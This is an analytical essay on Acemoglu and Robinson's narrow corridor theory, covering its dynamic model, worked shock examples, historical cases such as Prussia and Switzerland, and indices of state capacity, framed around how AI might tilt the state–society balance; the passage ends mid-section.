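# Testing whether AI shifts the balance between state capacity and civil liberty

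## The corridor between despotic and absent states

In *The Narrow Corridor: States, Societies, and the Fate of Liberty* (2019), the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson argue that people live freely only where the state is strong enough to enforce laws and society is organised enough to keep the state in check. A state that outgrows society becomes despotic. If society keeps the state weak, people suffer from one another's violence or from customs that nobody dares to break. Liberty exists in the corridor between these two conditions, which is narrow because the state and society each keep trying to get ahead of the other.

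Since then, some writers have used the theory to argue for stronger states, and others to ask what artificial intelligence could do to free societies. That question can be answered only if both sides of the theory are clearly defined, and the usual way of talking about them leaves one unclear.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2022), in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, draw the theory as a graph with the power of society on the horizontal axis and state capacity on the vertical axis. Each country is a point on the graph. Countries further to the right have people who are better able to organise and resist, and countries higher up have governments that are better able to get their decisions carried out. The corridor runs diagonally from the lower left towards the upper right and covers the points where society's power and state capacity are close enough for both to keep growing.

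China is above the corridor, high and to the left; Lebanon is below it, low and to the right; and Britain is high up inside it. The book's names for the types of state all borrow the word "Leviathan", which the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes used for the all-powerful state.

| Type of state | Name in the book | State capacity | Power of society | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Despotic | Despotic Leviathan | High | Low | China |
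| Absent | Absent Leviathan | Low | High | Lebanon |
| Inclusive | Shackled Leviathan | High | High | Britain |
| Paper | Paper Leviathan | Low | Low | Colombia |

On this account, the Chinese state has mostly dominated society since the fourth century BCE, when rulers advised by the statesman Shang Yang were building the state that became the Qin empire. In MIT News' *The permanent struggle for liberty*, Acemoglu says a despotic state becomes "more self-reinforcing" the longer it lasts, because it weakens the people who might have checked it.

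In *Political Economy of State Building*, Acemoglu (2015) traces the weakness of Lebanon's government to the country's religious communities (Druze, Maronites, Orthodox, Shias and Sunnis), which hold power themselves and do not want to give it up. In Britain, the state and society grew stronger together. Acemoglu and Robinson (2016), in *Paths to Inclusive Political Institutions*, argue that people in early modern England tolerated a more capable state because their norms gave them some confidence that they could control it.

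The paper state has ministries, courts and a constitution, but it can enforce little. Hajnal (2023), in *Commissioned Book Review*, describes its institutions as a means for elites to take the nation's wealth, with public services and the control of violence a much lower priority. Acemoglu and Robinson describe a Colombian road that went unbuilt for a century, and argue that elites who fear a mobilised public have reason to leave the state weak. The formal version of the theory has only three long-run outcomes, and the paper state is not a separate one.

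Britain's point on the graph should lie above China's as well as to its right. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that rulers who already dominate their society have little reason to invest in further state capacity, while rulers who face an organised public must keep improving the state to keep up with it. Constrained states therefore become the strongest in the long run.

### The Red Queen and the cage of norms

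Rivalry between state and society keeps a country in the corridor. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who runs a race with Alice and gets nowhere. Officials try to tax and regulate the people, the people organise to hold officials to account, and the officials then need better tools. Robinson told the interviewer Nick Spencer that the two sides end up standing still. They stand still only relative to each other. Both grow stronger in absolute terms, and the country moves further along the corridor.

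In eighteenth-century Britain, for example, the state raised more revenue, hired more staff and reorganised its means of repression. Popular protest had until then concerned local people and local grievances. According to Charles Tilly, whose account Acemoglu and Robinson adopt, people responded between 1758 and 1833 by forming associations and societies for particular causes and by pressing their claims nationally, because there was now a national state to address.

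The race can also go wrong by becoming zero-sum, with one side gaining only what the other loses, as Acemoglu and Robinson argue happened in Weimar Germany and in Chile under Salvador Allende. Where a country starts also matters. Robinson's example is the collapse of Soviet power, which pushed Poland into the corridor because it had the trade union Solidarity and a fairly weak communist state. Russia, with a strong security apparatus and little organised civil society, was too far from the corridor to enter it.

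A reviewer for the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, objects that if state and society both kept gaining power in this race for ever, a state with total power over society would eventually face a society with total power to resist it, which is impossible. This would defeat Acemoglu and Robinson's argument if power were a fixed quantity for the two sides to divide, but they mean capacities, and a tax office and a trade union can both get better at their work. The objection still exposes a gap, because they identify no point at which a state's tools would outrun any check that people could organise, and new technology might bring such a point closer.

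The book's other main idea, the cage of norms, is that customs can leave people with very little freedom even where the state does not threaten it. People without a state still need to prevent constant violence, and they often do so through strict customs that fix who may marry, trade, speak or lead. The Tiv of pre-colonial Nigeria had norms that stopped anyone from accumulating power, and these norms kept a state from forming. In India, Robinson argues, caste kept the race between state and society from starting, even though the country had an ancient tradition of assemblies much like Europe's.

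Stabroek News' *Democracy on a knife-edge* (2019), a review of the book, includes an exchange from a refugee camp that illustrates the dangers of both despotic and absent states. One man complains that his government is the biggest thief of all. A shopkeeper thanks God that his own people do not have that problem, since they just steal from each other.

A stronger state does not necessarily free people from the cage of norms. The Cato reviewer notes that states often enforce customs instead, as Saudi Arabia's rulers have done with religious law because it suited them. This is a fair correction, and Acemoglu and Robinson supply the Saudi example themselves. Rulers tend to attack norms that threaten their own power and to leave the others alone or enforce them.

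### Two sides and an outcome

The theory thus has three quantities in it, and they need separate definitions.

State capacity is a state's ability to tax, keep order, administer and otherwise carry out its decisions. The idea goes back to the sociologist Michael Mann, who called it infrastructural power. A state can have high capacity even if its decisions are unwise or its rulers unelected. The crudest measure is tax revenue as a share of national income, which Acemoglu and Robinson put at close to 50% in western and northern Europe and below 10% in many countries of sub-Saharan Africa.

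The power of society is the ability of people outside the state to organise, act together, and resist or constrain the state. They may do this by voting, striking, protesting or fighting. Acemoglu and Robinson draw on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who found that groups act together successfully when they can communicate, trust one another, monitor and punish cheats, and settle their own disputes.

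This second definition is the weaker of the two. Dixit (2021), in *Somewhere in the Middle You Can Survive*, a review in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, argues that "state" and "society" each need to be broken down, because so much goes on inside them. Lebanon supports this. Its communities are very well organised to block the government but badly placed to achieve anything together. The country belongs far to the right of the graph if society's power is measured by the ability to block the government, but it might belong near the left if that power is measured by the ability to act jointly. Measuring society's power with a single number therefore requires deciding which ability counts for more.

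Civil liberty means people's actual freedom from coercion by the state or by others. Acemoglu and Robinson follow John Locke in requiring that people be free from "violence, intimidation, and other demeaning acts" and able to make real choices about their lives. Their theory treats liberty in this sense as an outcome, rather than an axis, and predicts it in countries where state and society are in balance.

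The familiar phrase "state capacity versus civil liberty" therefore puts liberty, which is an outcome, in the place of society's power, which is one of the two sides. It also wrongly implies that any gain in state capacity reduces citizens' freedom. If a country's tax office and police get much better at their work while its courts, newspapers and unions get much better at exposing abuses, the state and society both become more powerful, and liberty may well increase too.

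Confusing society's power with civil liberty is especially damaging in a test. The theory's central claim is that a balance between state and society produces liberty. If a researcher measures society's power with a civil-liberties score, the outcome is built into the balance and the claim can hardly fail. The researcher would also miss the early stage of a decline, when unions and newspapers have already weakened but nobody has yet jailed an opponent.

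The Cato reviewer makes a related criticism of the book, that it confuses the power of the people with the liberty of individuals, and notes that elected assemblies can be despotic. The criticism is partly unfair, since under the cage of norms social control is strong and individuals are unfree. But it is a good reason to measure popular power and individual liberty separately and test how closely they move together.

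### The claim about AI

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could push countries out of the corridor in either direction, toward a despotic state or an absent one. The paper defines AGI as AI that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks.

Cheap surveillance and automated administration could push a country towards a despotic state by letting its government watch and control people more than was possible before. On the graph, the country would move up faster than it moved right. If individuals and private groups took up AI faster than governments did, they could evade or overwhelm the authorities, and the country would slide towards an absent state. A benign path is also possible, in which governments serve people better and citizens gain new ways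 to take part in decisions. The country would then move along the corridor.

The paper supports this with history and reasoning. It argues that the printing press and industrialisation forced states to renegotiate their relations with their peoples, and that the internet has recently made it easier to mobilise against governments. Much of the rest is a set of proposals, such as privacy-protecting technology and human oversight of automated agencies. The paper does not measure either side of the balance or estimate how far or how fast any country might move. Its abstract describes a balance between "state capacity and individual liberty", which does not match the theory, while its account of the corridor follows the theory in describing a balance between state capacity and "societal power".

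If AI can push countries either way, any observed movement is consistent with the claim. The claim is testable only if it predicts which countries will move in which direction, and the corridor theory does make such a prediction. If two countries with equally strong societies experience the same technology shock, one that favours the state, the country with the more capable state is more likely to become despotic. The other may benefit if the extra capacity moves it from the absent region into the corridor. The average effect across all countries could therefore be near zero even if AI was changing many of them a great deal.

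### What a test needs

Testing whether AI shifts the balance requires measures of state capacity and society's power that share no components. If both indices include the impartiality of courts, they will rise and fall together whatever AI does. Civil liberty is the outcome, so it needs its own measure.

A test also needs a measure of exposure, meaning how much a country or locality actually uses AI. Bullock and colleagues warn against confusing what AI systems can do with what anyone has deployed. In one case they cite, a tax department acquired a model that identified bogus firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. But the department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no procedure for acting on the model's flags, so the state gained much less capacity than the model's accuracy would suggest.

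The last requirement, and the hardest to meet, is an estimate of what would have happened without AI. Around the time the book came out, Spencer told Robinson that democracy had been in reverse for about ten years. Robinson replied that it had waned before, in long cycles, and could keep declining for a decade. He pointed to disillusionment with institutions as what drives countries out of the corridor, and did not mention AI. Simply comparing countries before and after powerful AI arrives will therefore attribute to AI a decline that was already under way. The test has to compare places that were on similar paths and then adopted AI to different degrees.

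## The model behind the corridor and what it predicts

The idea that the same technology shock could free one country and ruin another comes from a mathematical model that Acemoglu and Robinson published in the *American Political Science Review*. The model has two players, the elite who run the state and everyone else, called society. At every moment, each player decides how much effort to put into building its own capacity. The corridor is the set of starting points from which both players end up building as much capacity as they can.

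### The contest

Let x be the power of society and s be state capacity, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Society and the elite compete for the country's income, and the winner takes all of it. The elite wins if s is at least as large as x plus a random number, which stands for the unpredictable part of a conflict. The elite's chance of winning, H(s−x), therefore depends on the gap between the two capacities. It is one half when they are equal and approaches one as the state pulls ahead. The players don't have to actually fight, since Acemoglu and Robinson (2017) note in *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States*, an early version of the paper, that the results are the same if the players split the income according to their chances of winning.

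A player's effort depends on how much a little extra capacity would improve its chance of winning. This is the slope of H, written h. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that h is largest when the gap is zero and falls equally as the gap widens in either direction. A small advantage often decides a contest between equals, but when one side is far ahead, a little more effort by either side hardly matters because the result is nearly certain. The weaker side gives up, and the stronger side eases off too because it has no close rival. Economists call this the discouragement effect. Measuring the lead as a ratio of the two capacities instead of a difference gives much the same result.

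The other main assumption is that capacity is harder to build from a low base. Britain's excise tax, for example, needed trained, paid and supervised officers all over the country before it could work well, but once they were in place, raising more revenue cost less. When capacity is below a threshold γ, the model adds a cost to each unit of effort equal to the gap between γ and current capacity.

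Together these assumptions give one equation for society and a twin for the state:

dx/dt = max{(c′)⁻¹[h(x−s) − max(γ−x, 0)], 0} − δ

ds/dt = max{(c′)⁻¹[h(s−x) − max(γ−s, 0)], 0} − δ

On the left, dx/dt is the speed at which society's power changes. The term h(x−s) is the value to society of the improved chances that an extra unit of capacity brings, and max(γ−x, 0) is the surcharge, which is zero once x passes the threshold. The ordinary cost of effort is c, and c′ is the cost of a little more effort. The function (c′)⁻¹ gives the level of effort at which c′ equals h(x−s) minus the surcharge. The outer max keeps effort from falling below zero. The term δ is the rate at which neglected capacity decays, as tax registers go out of date and associations lose members. The state's equation works in the same way, and the published model also lets the two sides have different costs and thresholds.

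These equations have three stable end points. In the inclusive state, both capacities reach 1 because the state and society are evenly matched and keep pushing each other. In the despotic state, society's power (x) falls to 0 and state capacity (s) settles between γ and 1, at the level where the small remaining gain just offsets upkeep. The absent state is the reverse, with s at 0 and x between γ and 1.

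This assumes that the players are short-sighted, with each generation ignoring what its efforts will be worth to the next. Acemoglu and Robinson also prove a version with players who look ahead. The three end points remain if the players are impatient enough, but if they are patient enough only the inclusive state remains, because a patient society with no power would accept the surcharge until it passed the threshold and enjoy the benefits from then on.

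One weakness of the model is how impatient people in it must be. In a simulation for the 2017 version, Acemoglu and Robinson find that behaviour matches the short-sighted case above a discount rate of 60 but is very different at 30. At a rate of 60, a generation lasts on average a sixtieth of a time unit, during which neglected capacity decays by less than 0.002. Acemoglu and Robinson defend the assumption by noting that elites may die out or lose their state to a conqueror, but neither happens that fast compared with how slowly a neglected tax office decays. People who care about their grandchildren's freedom might escape despotism more often than the short-sighted model implies.

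### One shock in three countries

This worked example uses h(z) = ½(1 + cos πz) for gaps between −1 and 1, c(i) = 1.5i², γ = 0.4 and δ = 0.1. Since c′(i) = 3i, effort is a third of the gain that remains after the surcharge. Capacity grows if that remainder is more than 0.3 and shrinks if it is less.

The values that Acemoglu and Robinson print for their simulated figure would not work here, because they make extra capacity worth at most 0.6 to either side, while the marginal cost of upkeep is 0.65. Even perfectly matched rivals would let their capacities decay, so the inclusive state would not exist.

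With the numbers above, and with society's power listed first, the inclusive state is at (1, 1), the despotic state at (0, 0.63) and the absent state at (0.63, 0). Suppose a new technology adds 0.15 to state capacity in three countries.

| Country | Before the shock | Heading for | After the shock | Heading for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong-state country | (0.30, 0.75) | Inclusive state | (0.30, 0.90) | Despotic state |
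| Weak-state country | (0.50, 0.05) | Absent state | (0.50, 0.20) | Inclusive state |
| Balanced country | (0.60, 0.60) | Inclusive state | (0.60, 0.75) | Inclusive state |

In the strong-state country the gap starts at 0.45, where h is 0.58. Subtracting the surcharge of 0.10 on society leaves 0.48, so society's power grows. The shock widens the gap to 0.60 and cuts h to 0.35. Subtracting the surcharge now leaves only 0.25, so society's power starts to shrink. This raises the surcharge and widens the gap further, until society's power reaches zero. The state's power grows a little at first, but without competition from society it then falls to 0.63, below its level before the technology arrived.

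In the weak-state country h is also 0.58 at first, but the state's surcharge is 0.35, so the state is shrinking. The shock narrows the gap and cuts the surcharge, leaving the state with 0.59. The state begins to grow, and the country enters the corridor. In the balanced country both sides grow a little more slowly than before but still reach (1, 1).

After the shock, one country has lost its liberty, one has gained it and one has barely changed. Someone who counted free countries would conclude that the technology had done nothing, because two of the three were heading for an inclusive state before the shock and two are afterwards. Averages of the two capacities would also mislead. Average long-run state capacity rises from 0.67 to 0.88 and the average power of society falls from 0.88 to 0.67, which looks like a mild tilt towards the state everywhere.

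The average effect of a technology also depends on the size of the shock and on how many countries are near each edge of the corridor. The edge is at a state capacity of about 0.81 in the strong-state country and about 0.16 in the weak-state country. A shock of 0.05 would move neither country across. A shock of 0.10 would make the strong-state country despotic without bringing the weak-state country into the corridor, so the technology would look purely harmful. The weak-state country enters the corridor only when the shock reaches about 0.11.

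The balanced country is safe against a state shock of any size, because once society's power is above about 0.38, even a state at full capacity cannot get far enough ahead to discourage it. This safety depends on state capacity being capped at 1. If a technology lifted that cap for the state alone, a large enough shock could tip any society into despotism. The model cannot settle whether AI could do this, so any answer has to be added as an assumption.

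### War in Prussia, Switzerland and Montenegro

Acemoglu and Robinson illustrate the model with Prussia, Switzerland and Montenegro, which were similar in many ways around 1600 and all faced war. Prussia, through its union with Brandenburg, shared the institutions of the Holy Roman Empire with Switzerland. Switzerland and Montenegro were both mountainous herding societies with clans and feuds. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, the difference was how strong each state was to begin with.

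Switzerland began with a pact in 1291, when men from the cantons of Uri, Schwyz and Unterwalden swore to help one another and to accept no judge from outside their valleys. The cantons held assemblies and regularly renewed their oaths, so society could act together. The Habsburg dukes kept trying to restore the power of local lords, and lost battles at Morgarten in 1315 and Sempach in 1386. The threat persuaded independent-minded cantons to accept some central authority, and after 1415 their delegates met regularly. War strengthened the Swiss state, but society was strong enough to control it.

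Prussia's ruler also needed the consent of representative bodies, the Estates, to raise taxes. The Thirty Years' War devastated the country, and Frederick William, who came to power in 1640, wanted a proper army. In 1653 the Estates granted him 530,000 thalers over six years and the right to collect the money himself. In return, he exempted the nobles from tax. Two years later he set up a war commissariat that both collected taxes and organised the army. By 1659 the Estates had retreated to local business, and he had arrested or intimidated their leading activists. Acemoglu and Robinson read this as a case of war pushing a country out of the corridor.

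In Montenegro, continual fighting against the Ottomans led the clans to coordinate more, but it never produced a state. The ruling bishop Njegoš tried to build one in the 1840s and faced revolts. When his successor Danilo tried to raise taxes in 1853, three clans declared independence. A member of one of those clans assassinated him in 1860.

The comparison illustrates well how one kind of shock can have three results, but it is a much weaker test of the model. Acemoglu and Robinson have no measure of where the edges of the corridor lay in 1600, so they infer each country's starting position partly from what happened to it later. A small initial difference inferred this way could explain almost any divergence between similar countries. Acemoglu and Robinson also chose the three cases because the outcomes differed. The 2017 version applies the same argument to Athens, Sparta and the Mani peninsula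 in Greece.

Acemoglu and Robinson do offer one comparison that could have contradicted their model. If balance produces the most capable states, Switzerland should have collected more tax than Prussia. Prussian taxes were about 5% of national income in 1860. Swiss federal taxes were only about 1.8% between 1860 and 1880, but the cantons and towns raised far more than the federal government, and Acemoglu and Robinson put the Swiss total at about 10%. They found no historical estimates of cantonal taxes, so they rely on later figures, such as those for 1965, when local income taxes were over 11 times the federal ones and local corporate taxes over 4 times. For the total to reach 10%, local governments in 1860 must have collected about four and a half times as much as the federal government. That ratio is plausible, since there was no federal income tax then, but it is extrapolated across a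 century, and the Swiss lead depends entirely on it.

### Three predictions that could fail

Acemoglu and Robinson draw three testable predictions from the model. The worked example shows what each one means, but not whether the evidence supports it.

State capacity should end up highest where state and society are in balance. In the model, three countries that start with society's power at 0.30 and state capacity at 0.05, 0.50 and 0.90 end up with state capacity of 0, 1 and 0.63. A straight line through these points would hide the pattern, because the middle country does best. The model contradicts the political scientists Samuel Huntington and Francis Fukuyama, who argued that a strong state should come first and democracy later, because in the model democracy does not follow if the state gets too far ahead of society.

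Escape should get harder the longer a country stays on the path to despotism or to an absent state. Just after the shock, the strong-state country is at (0.30, 0.90), and a boost of about 0.04 to society's power would bring it back into the corridor. Once it has settled at (0, 0.63), the boost must be about 0.22, more than five times as large. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that China will find it very hard to build an inclusive state, whatever happens to its income. By the same reasoning, if AI does push countries out of the corridor, early warning is very important.

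The last prediction compares two countries with equally powerful societies that receive the same pro-state shock. The one with the stronger state is more likely to turn despotic and less likely to stay on the path to an absent state. For example, if society's power is 0.30 and the shock is 0.15, a country with a state capacity of 0.60 stays in the corridor, while one at 0.75 leaves it. This prediction is the best suited to AI because testing it requires knowing which country has the more capable state, but not exactly where the corridor's edges are. The test also requires that the two societies really are equally powerful and that the technology reached both countries to the same degree.

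### What the model leaves out

AI may change the cost of state capacity, although it is convenient to treat AI as a one-off addition to capacity. A police force that can search camera footage automatically pays less for each further increase in surveillance, year after year. The published model has no process by which technology changes costs over time, but in the 2017 version Acemoglu and Robinson compare otherwise similar worlds with different costs. They find that a despotic state settles at a higher capacity if capacity costs less to maintain, and that such changes in cost also move the edges of the corridor.

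The worked example supports this. Suppose nobody adds anything to state capacity, but a technology halves the state's ordinary cost of effort. The strong-state country at (0.30, 0.75) now turns despotic, because the state grows too strong before society can get past its threshold. It ends at (0, 0.75) instead of (0, 0.63), so the despotic state is also more capable than before. The weak-state country still enters the corridor. If the technology halves the cost for both sides, the strong-state country does not turn despotic, and the level of power at which a society can withstand any state falls from 0.38 to 0.32. It therefore matters a great deal whether unions, newspapers and opposition parties get the same tools as the police, at the same price.

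The model also has no place for firms, although companies build most AI and might become a third power. Foreign powers enter only as a threat that suddenly raises state capacity, so they cannot sell a government surveillance equipment or fund its opposition. Each side is a single player with a single aim, a simplification that Dixit objected to in the book.

The baseline model also understates the difficulties of very poor countries. A state and society that both have no capacity are perfectly balanced, and in the worked example they would grow together to (1, 1). Acemoglu and Robinson recognise the problem. Many despotic states in history became absent ones directly, or the reverse, but in the baseline model this change can happen only through the corridor. In a variant, they make the surcharge depend on which side is weaker, and the corridor then disappears when both capacities are low.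 A country with a weak state and a weak society could therefore move directly between an absent state and a despotic one. For such countries, a pro-state shock is more dangerous than the baseline model implies.

*Near-critical interior dynamics in a model of state–society interaction* (Kavadar, Demirci and Isik, 2026) builds the corridor from different equations, which biologists use for competing species. State and society each grow more slowly as either gets larger. The model has one long-run outcome, in which both survive, and countries pass slowly through the corridor on the way there. Two numbers measure how much each side holds back the other, and the passage becomes very slow as their product approaches 1.

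On this account a one-off shock has no permanent effect, because the country eventually returns to the same outcome. Only a lasting change in how strongly the sides restrain each other would change that outcome. But Kavadar and colleagues get a single outcome partly by excluding the parameter values that would produce more than one. Their example of a country near the critical point also uses 0.48 and 0.55, whose product is 0.26, far below 1. They suggest adding a third centre of power and letting the parameters change over time, two features missing from Acemoglu and Robinson's model.

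*The Narrow Corridor of Stable Solutions in an Extended Osipov–Lanchester Model* (2025) starts from equations for losses in battle. Its corridor is the region of attitudes in which the state includes society and society supports the state. Autocracy appears when the state's inclusiveness falls to zero. In this model, a technology would matter only if it changed how the two sides treat each other, for instance by letting rulers do without public support.

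Nobody has fitted any of these three models to data. In *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States* (2018, revised draft), Acemoglu and Robinson concede that the link between the investments in their model and anything measurable is less clear than it would be in a more detailed model. The models differ on whether a temporary shock can have permanent effects, but it would be hard to tell from a few years of data whether a country has left the corridor for good or is returning very slowly.

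## How state capacity is measured

Researchers need a number for a country's state capacity to place it on the corridor graph. Several teams have estimated this number for most of the world's countries. Their estimates are very similar for Denmark and Somalia but differ for strong states that nobody restrains. These states matter most if AI helps governments dominate their societies.

### Capacity, size, quality and restraint

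State capacity depends on how well a state does the things it attempts, though people easily confuse it with the size of government. *Assessing State Capacity Libertarianism* (Murphy and O'Reilly, 2020) gives both Sweden and Singapore as examples of capable states, although Sweden's government does far more. A government that chooses to cut taxes has lost no capacity if it could raise them again.

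Quality of government usually refers to how officials treat people, such as whether they follow the law and refuse bribes. Restraint means whether courts, voters or organised groups can stop the rulers. In *State Capacity as Power*, Lindvall and Teorell (2016) treat quality of government as a set of limits on how a state uses its power, and use "capacity" only for how much power it has. They illustrate the difference between capacity and unrestrained rule with Michael Mann's example from Lewis Carroll, in which the queen's despotic power lets her order Alice's beheading, while her capacity is her ability to hunt Alice down.

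An outside expert who sees only that a state's tax bills are unfair cannot tell whether the state lacks the capacity to tax. If the ruler wants friends to pay nothing and the tax office exempts them, the system is unjust, but the state is carrying out its ruler's decisions. If the ruler wants everyone to pay and the inspectors take bribes instead, the state has little capacity to tax. If the police in this second state can find every dissident, the expert also has to decide how far excellent policing makes up for a bad tax office.

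Lindvall and Teorell define state capacity as the strength of the causal link between a government's policy and the result it intends. Nobody can observe a causal link directly, so they propose measuring the resources that strengthen it: revenue, skilled officials and information. They would multiply these resources instead of adding them, because money is of little use to a state that knows nothing about its people.

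For example, one state might score 0.9 for revenue, 0.9 for information and 0.1 for its officials, while another scores 0.6 on all three. The first state has the higher average, at 0.63 against 0.60, but multiplying the scores gives it 0.08 against 0.22 for the second. The tax department that could identify bogus firms but had no procedure for acting on the results had the first state's problem. The two broad indices described next add up their components, so strength in one area can hide weakness in another.

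### Hanson and Sigman's index

Hanson and Sigman (2021), in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, define state capacity as the ability to perform a modern state's core functions: defence, internal order, basic administration and infrastructure, and raising revenue. They divide it into extractive capacity (collecting taxes), coercive capacity (maintaining order, by force if necessary) and administrative capacity (designing and delivering policy). They collected 21 indicators of these abilities, including tax revenue, military spending, the frequency of censuses and expert ratings of the bureaucracy. The data cover 1960 to 2015 and up to 163 countries in any one year.

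Their method treats capacity as a hidden quantity that affects every indicator to some extent. For each indicator, the model is

x = c + λy + ε

where x is the indicator's value in a given country and year, and y is the country's capacity in that year. The number λ is how strongly the indicator responds to capacity, c is a constant, and ε stands for everything else that affects the indicator. A computer searches for the values of y and λ that best account for all the indicators at once. This is like estimating pupils' ability from their marks in many exams, some of which are more revealing than others. A country does not need data on all 21 indicators to get a score, and the typical country has 12 in a given year.

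Hanson and Sigman also tried to separate extractive, coercive and administrative capacity by using models with two or three hidden quantities, but these models never produced stable estimates. They conclude that the abilities depend on one another, since police and clerks need wages and tax collectors need enforcement. That is plausible for the past, but a single score is a drawback for studying AI. If AI made a government much better at policing and no better at anything else, the score would show only a small improvement in general capacity.

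As one check on their index, Hanson and Sigman used an experiment by Alberto Chong and colleagues, who posted ten undeliverable letters to each of 159 countries and recorded whether and when they came back. The index runs from about −2.3 to 3.0. Among countries with the same income per person, a score one point higher was associated with about 21 percentage points more letters returned, and with a return 69 days sooner. This is good evidence that the index reflects competence, because returning a letter takes competence and has little to do with politics.

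In *The State Capacity Dataset*, Hanson and Sigman tried to keep restraint on government out of their index by rejecting measures of corruption and democratic accountability. But they included a rating of whether officials respect the law, from the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), which asks several specialists on each country to score its institutions. This rating has a correlation of 0.80 with the finished index, where 1 would be a perfect match. They also included a commercial rating of "law and order" that depends partly on whether the legal system is impartial. Restraint probably has only a modest effect on the index, because Singapore, whose rulers face few checks, still ranks among the top 25 countries.

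A more immediate problem is that the index stops in 2015. Our World in Data (2023), which republishes it, still had no later figures in July 2026. For now, researchers can use the index to measure state capacity before countries adopted modern AI, but not afterwards.

### An index that mixes capacity with restraint

O'Reilly and Murphy (2022), in *An Index Measuring State Capacity, 1789–2018*, cover a much longer period by relying entirely on V-Dem's ratings. The Quality of Government Institute (QoG) in Gothenburg distributes the data. The main version, QoG's *O'Reilly & Murphy Baseline State Capacity*, combines four ratings:

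- whether public spending benefits everyone or only favoured groups
- whether officials apply the law rigorously and impartially
- the rule of law
- how much of its territory the state controls

A longer version, QoG's *O'Reilly & Murphy Comprehensive State Capacity Index*, adds the state's main source of revenue and the equality of basic education.

O'Reilly and Murphy combine the ratings by principal component analysis. Each country is a point in a space with one axis for each rating. Each rating is scaled so that its average is zero and one unit is its standard deviation, a typical distance from the average. Countries that do well on one rating tend to do well on the others, so the points form a long, thin cloud. The first principal component is the line along which the points are most spread out, and a country's score is its position along that line.

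The score is a weighted sum of the four ratings, with weights chosen to spread countries out as much as possible while the squares of the weights add up to one. If all four ratings are equally correlated, each weight is one half. The score measures whatever the ratings have most in common, whether or not that is capacity. Two of them rate whether officials obey the law, so much of what the four have in common is restraint.

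The table shows how this affects three imaginary states, with each weight set at one half.

| State | Public goods | Impartial officials | Rule of law | Territory | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law-abiding state that has lost control of a province | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Police state | 0.7 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.3 | −1.0 |
| The same police state with AI surveillance | 0.7 | −2.0 | −2.0 | 0.8 | −1.25 |

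The police state scores far below a state that cannot govern one of its own provinces. If AI surveillance strengthens the police state's control over its territory and lets its officials act more arbitrarily, its score falls further. The country would move down on the corridor graph even though its government had become better at getting its way. A researcher using the index could mistake a move towards despotism for a move towards an absent state.

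The index also builds in a correlation between the graph's two axes. Suppose two of the four ratings measure capacity perfectly and the other two measure restraint perfectly. Suppose also that restraint depends entirely on society's power, and that capacity is unrelated to society's power across countries. An index that weights the four ratings equally would still have a correlation of 0.71 with society's power, and many countries would look more balanced than they are. This matters because *A New Measure of State Capacity, 1789-2018* (2020), the working paper behind the index, used it to assess Acemoglu and Robinson's claim about balance.

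O'Reilly and Murphy can reasonably defend including the rule of law in their index. They are interested in whether a state can support markets, and a state that cannot enforce contracts or protect property is weak in an important way. Including the rule of law causes trouble only when a theory treats the state and the forces that check it as rivals. The index in their earlier article partly avoids this problem, because it used revenue source, public goods, territory and educational equality, without either of the legal ratings. It covers only 1970 to 2010, but a researcher could extend it.

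Even the earlier version has some of the same problem. A government gets a lower public-goods rating for spending on its supporters, even though its rulers may intend to spend that way. V-Dem's education question asks whether schooling is good enough for people to exercise their rights as citizens, so a regime that taught everyone arithmetic and obedience might score badly.

### Information and taxes

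Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues (2016), in *The Lay of the Land*, use a narrower measure, the state's ability to collect information. They argue that information is a state's most important resource, because it needs to know about people to tax them, conscript them or put down their rebellions. Information is also harder to concentrate in the capital than money or staff, because officials have to collect it across the whole country.

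The 2016 version has three components: a reliable census, a permanent statistical agency and the regular publication of statistical yearbooks. The final version, by Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues (2019), adds civil registers, which record events such as births and deaths, and population registers, which list a country's residents. It covers 85 states from 1789. The statistical method gives a state more credit for an institution that only very capable states have than for one that nearly every state has.

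An advantage of this index is that it measures what states have built rather than what experts think of them, so a dictatorship gets full credit for a good population register. But openness also raises a state's score, because a yearbook counts only if the state releases it, and Brambor and colleagues' definition of a modern census requires published results. A government that built a detailed secret file on every resident and stopped publishing statistics could therefore score lower even though it knew more about its population.

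Lee and Zhang measure state capacity using errors in the ages recorded in censuses. People who have little official reason to know their exact age tend to give one ending in zero or five. If a census has too many people aged 40 and too few aged 41, the state probably does not know its population well. Hanson and Sigman use this measure to check their own index, and the size of the error has a correlation of −0.74 with that index. The measure is clever because it does not rely on governments to report their own competence, but it becomes uninformative once everyone has a birth certificate.

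The simplest measure is tax revenue as a share of national income, which Acemoglu and Robinson used to compare Switzerland with Prussia. Hanson and Sigman warn that among capable states it mostly reflects how much the government has chosen to collect. The kind of tax is also informative, because an income tax requires records of what people earn, while customs duties are much easier to collect. The share of tax that comes from trade has a correlation of −0.67 with Hanson and Sigman's index, compared with 0.66 for total revenue.

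Measuring state capacity by tax revenue does not involve rating the courts or officials' conduct, but society still affects the result. Lindvall and Teorell discuss the political scientist Margaret Levi's idea of "quasi-voluntary compliance", in which people obey more readily if they think the rules are fair and expect others to obey too. A state may therefore collect more tax than its neighbour because its people trust it, even if its tax office is no better.

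### Similar scores, different answers

*On the Measurement of State Capacity* (Vaccaro, 2021) compared seven commonly used measures, including an earlier version of Hanson and Sigman's index, V-Dem's rating of impartial officials, the World Bank's ratings of government effectiveness and a well-known index of corruption. For 2005 to 2009, the correlation between any two of them was between 0.70 and 0.94. A single principal component accounted for 87% of the variation in all seven. On this evidence, the choice of measure should hardly matter.

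Vaccaro then repeated published studies with different measures of state capacity. One, a 2008 study by Hanna Bäck and Axel Hadenius, had found that a little more democracy goes with lower capacity in very undemocratic countries and with higher capacity in more democratic ones. The table gives Vaccaro's results, with each measure of capacity scaled from 0 to 1. The first number is the effect of slightly more democracy in a country that has none. The second is the coefficient on democracy squared, which determines how that effect changes as democracy increases.

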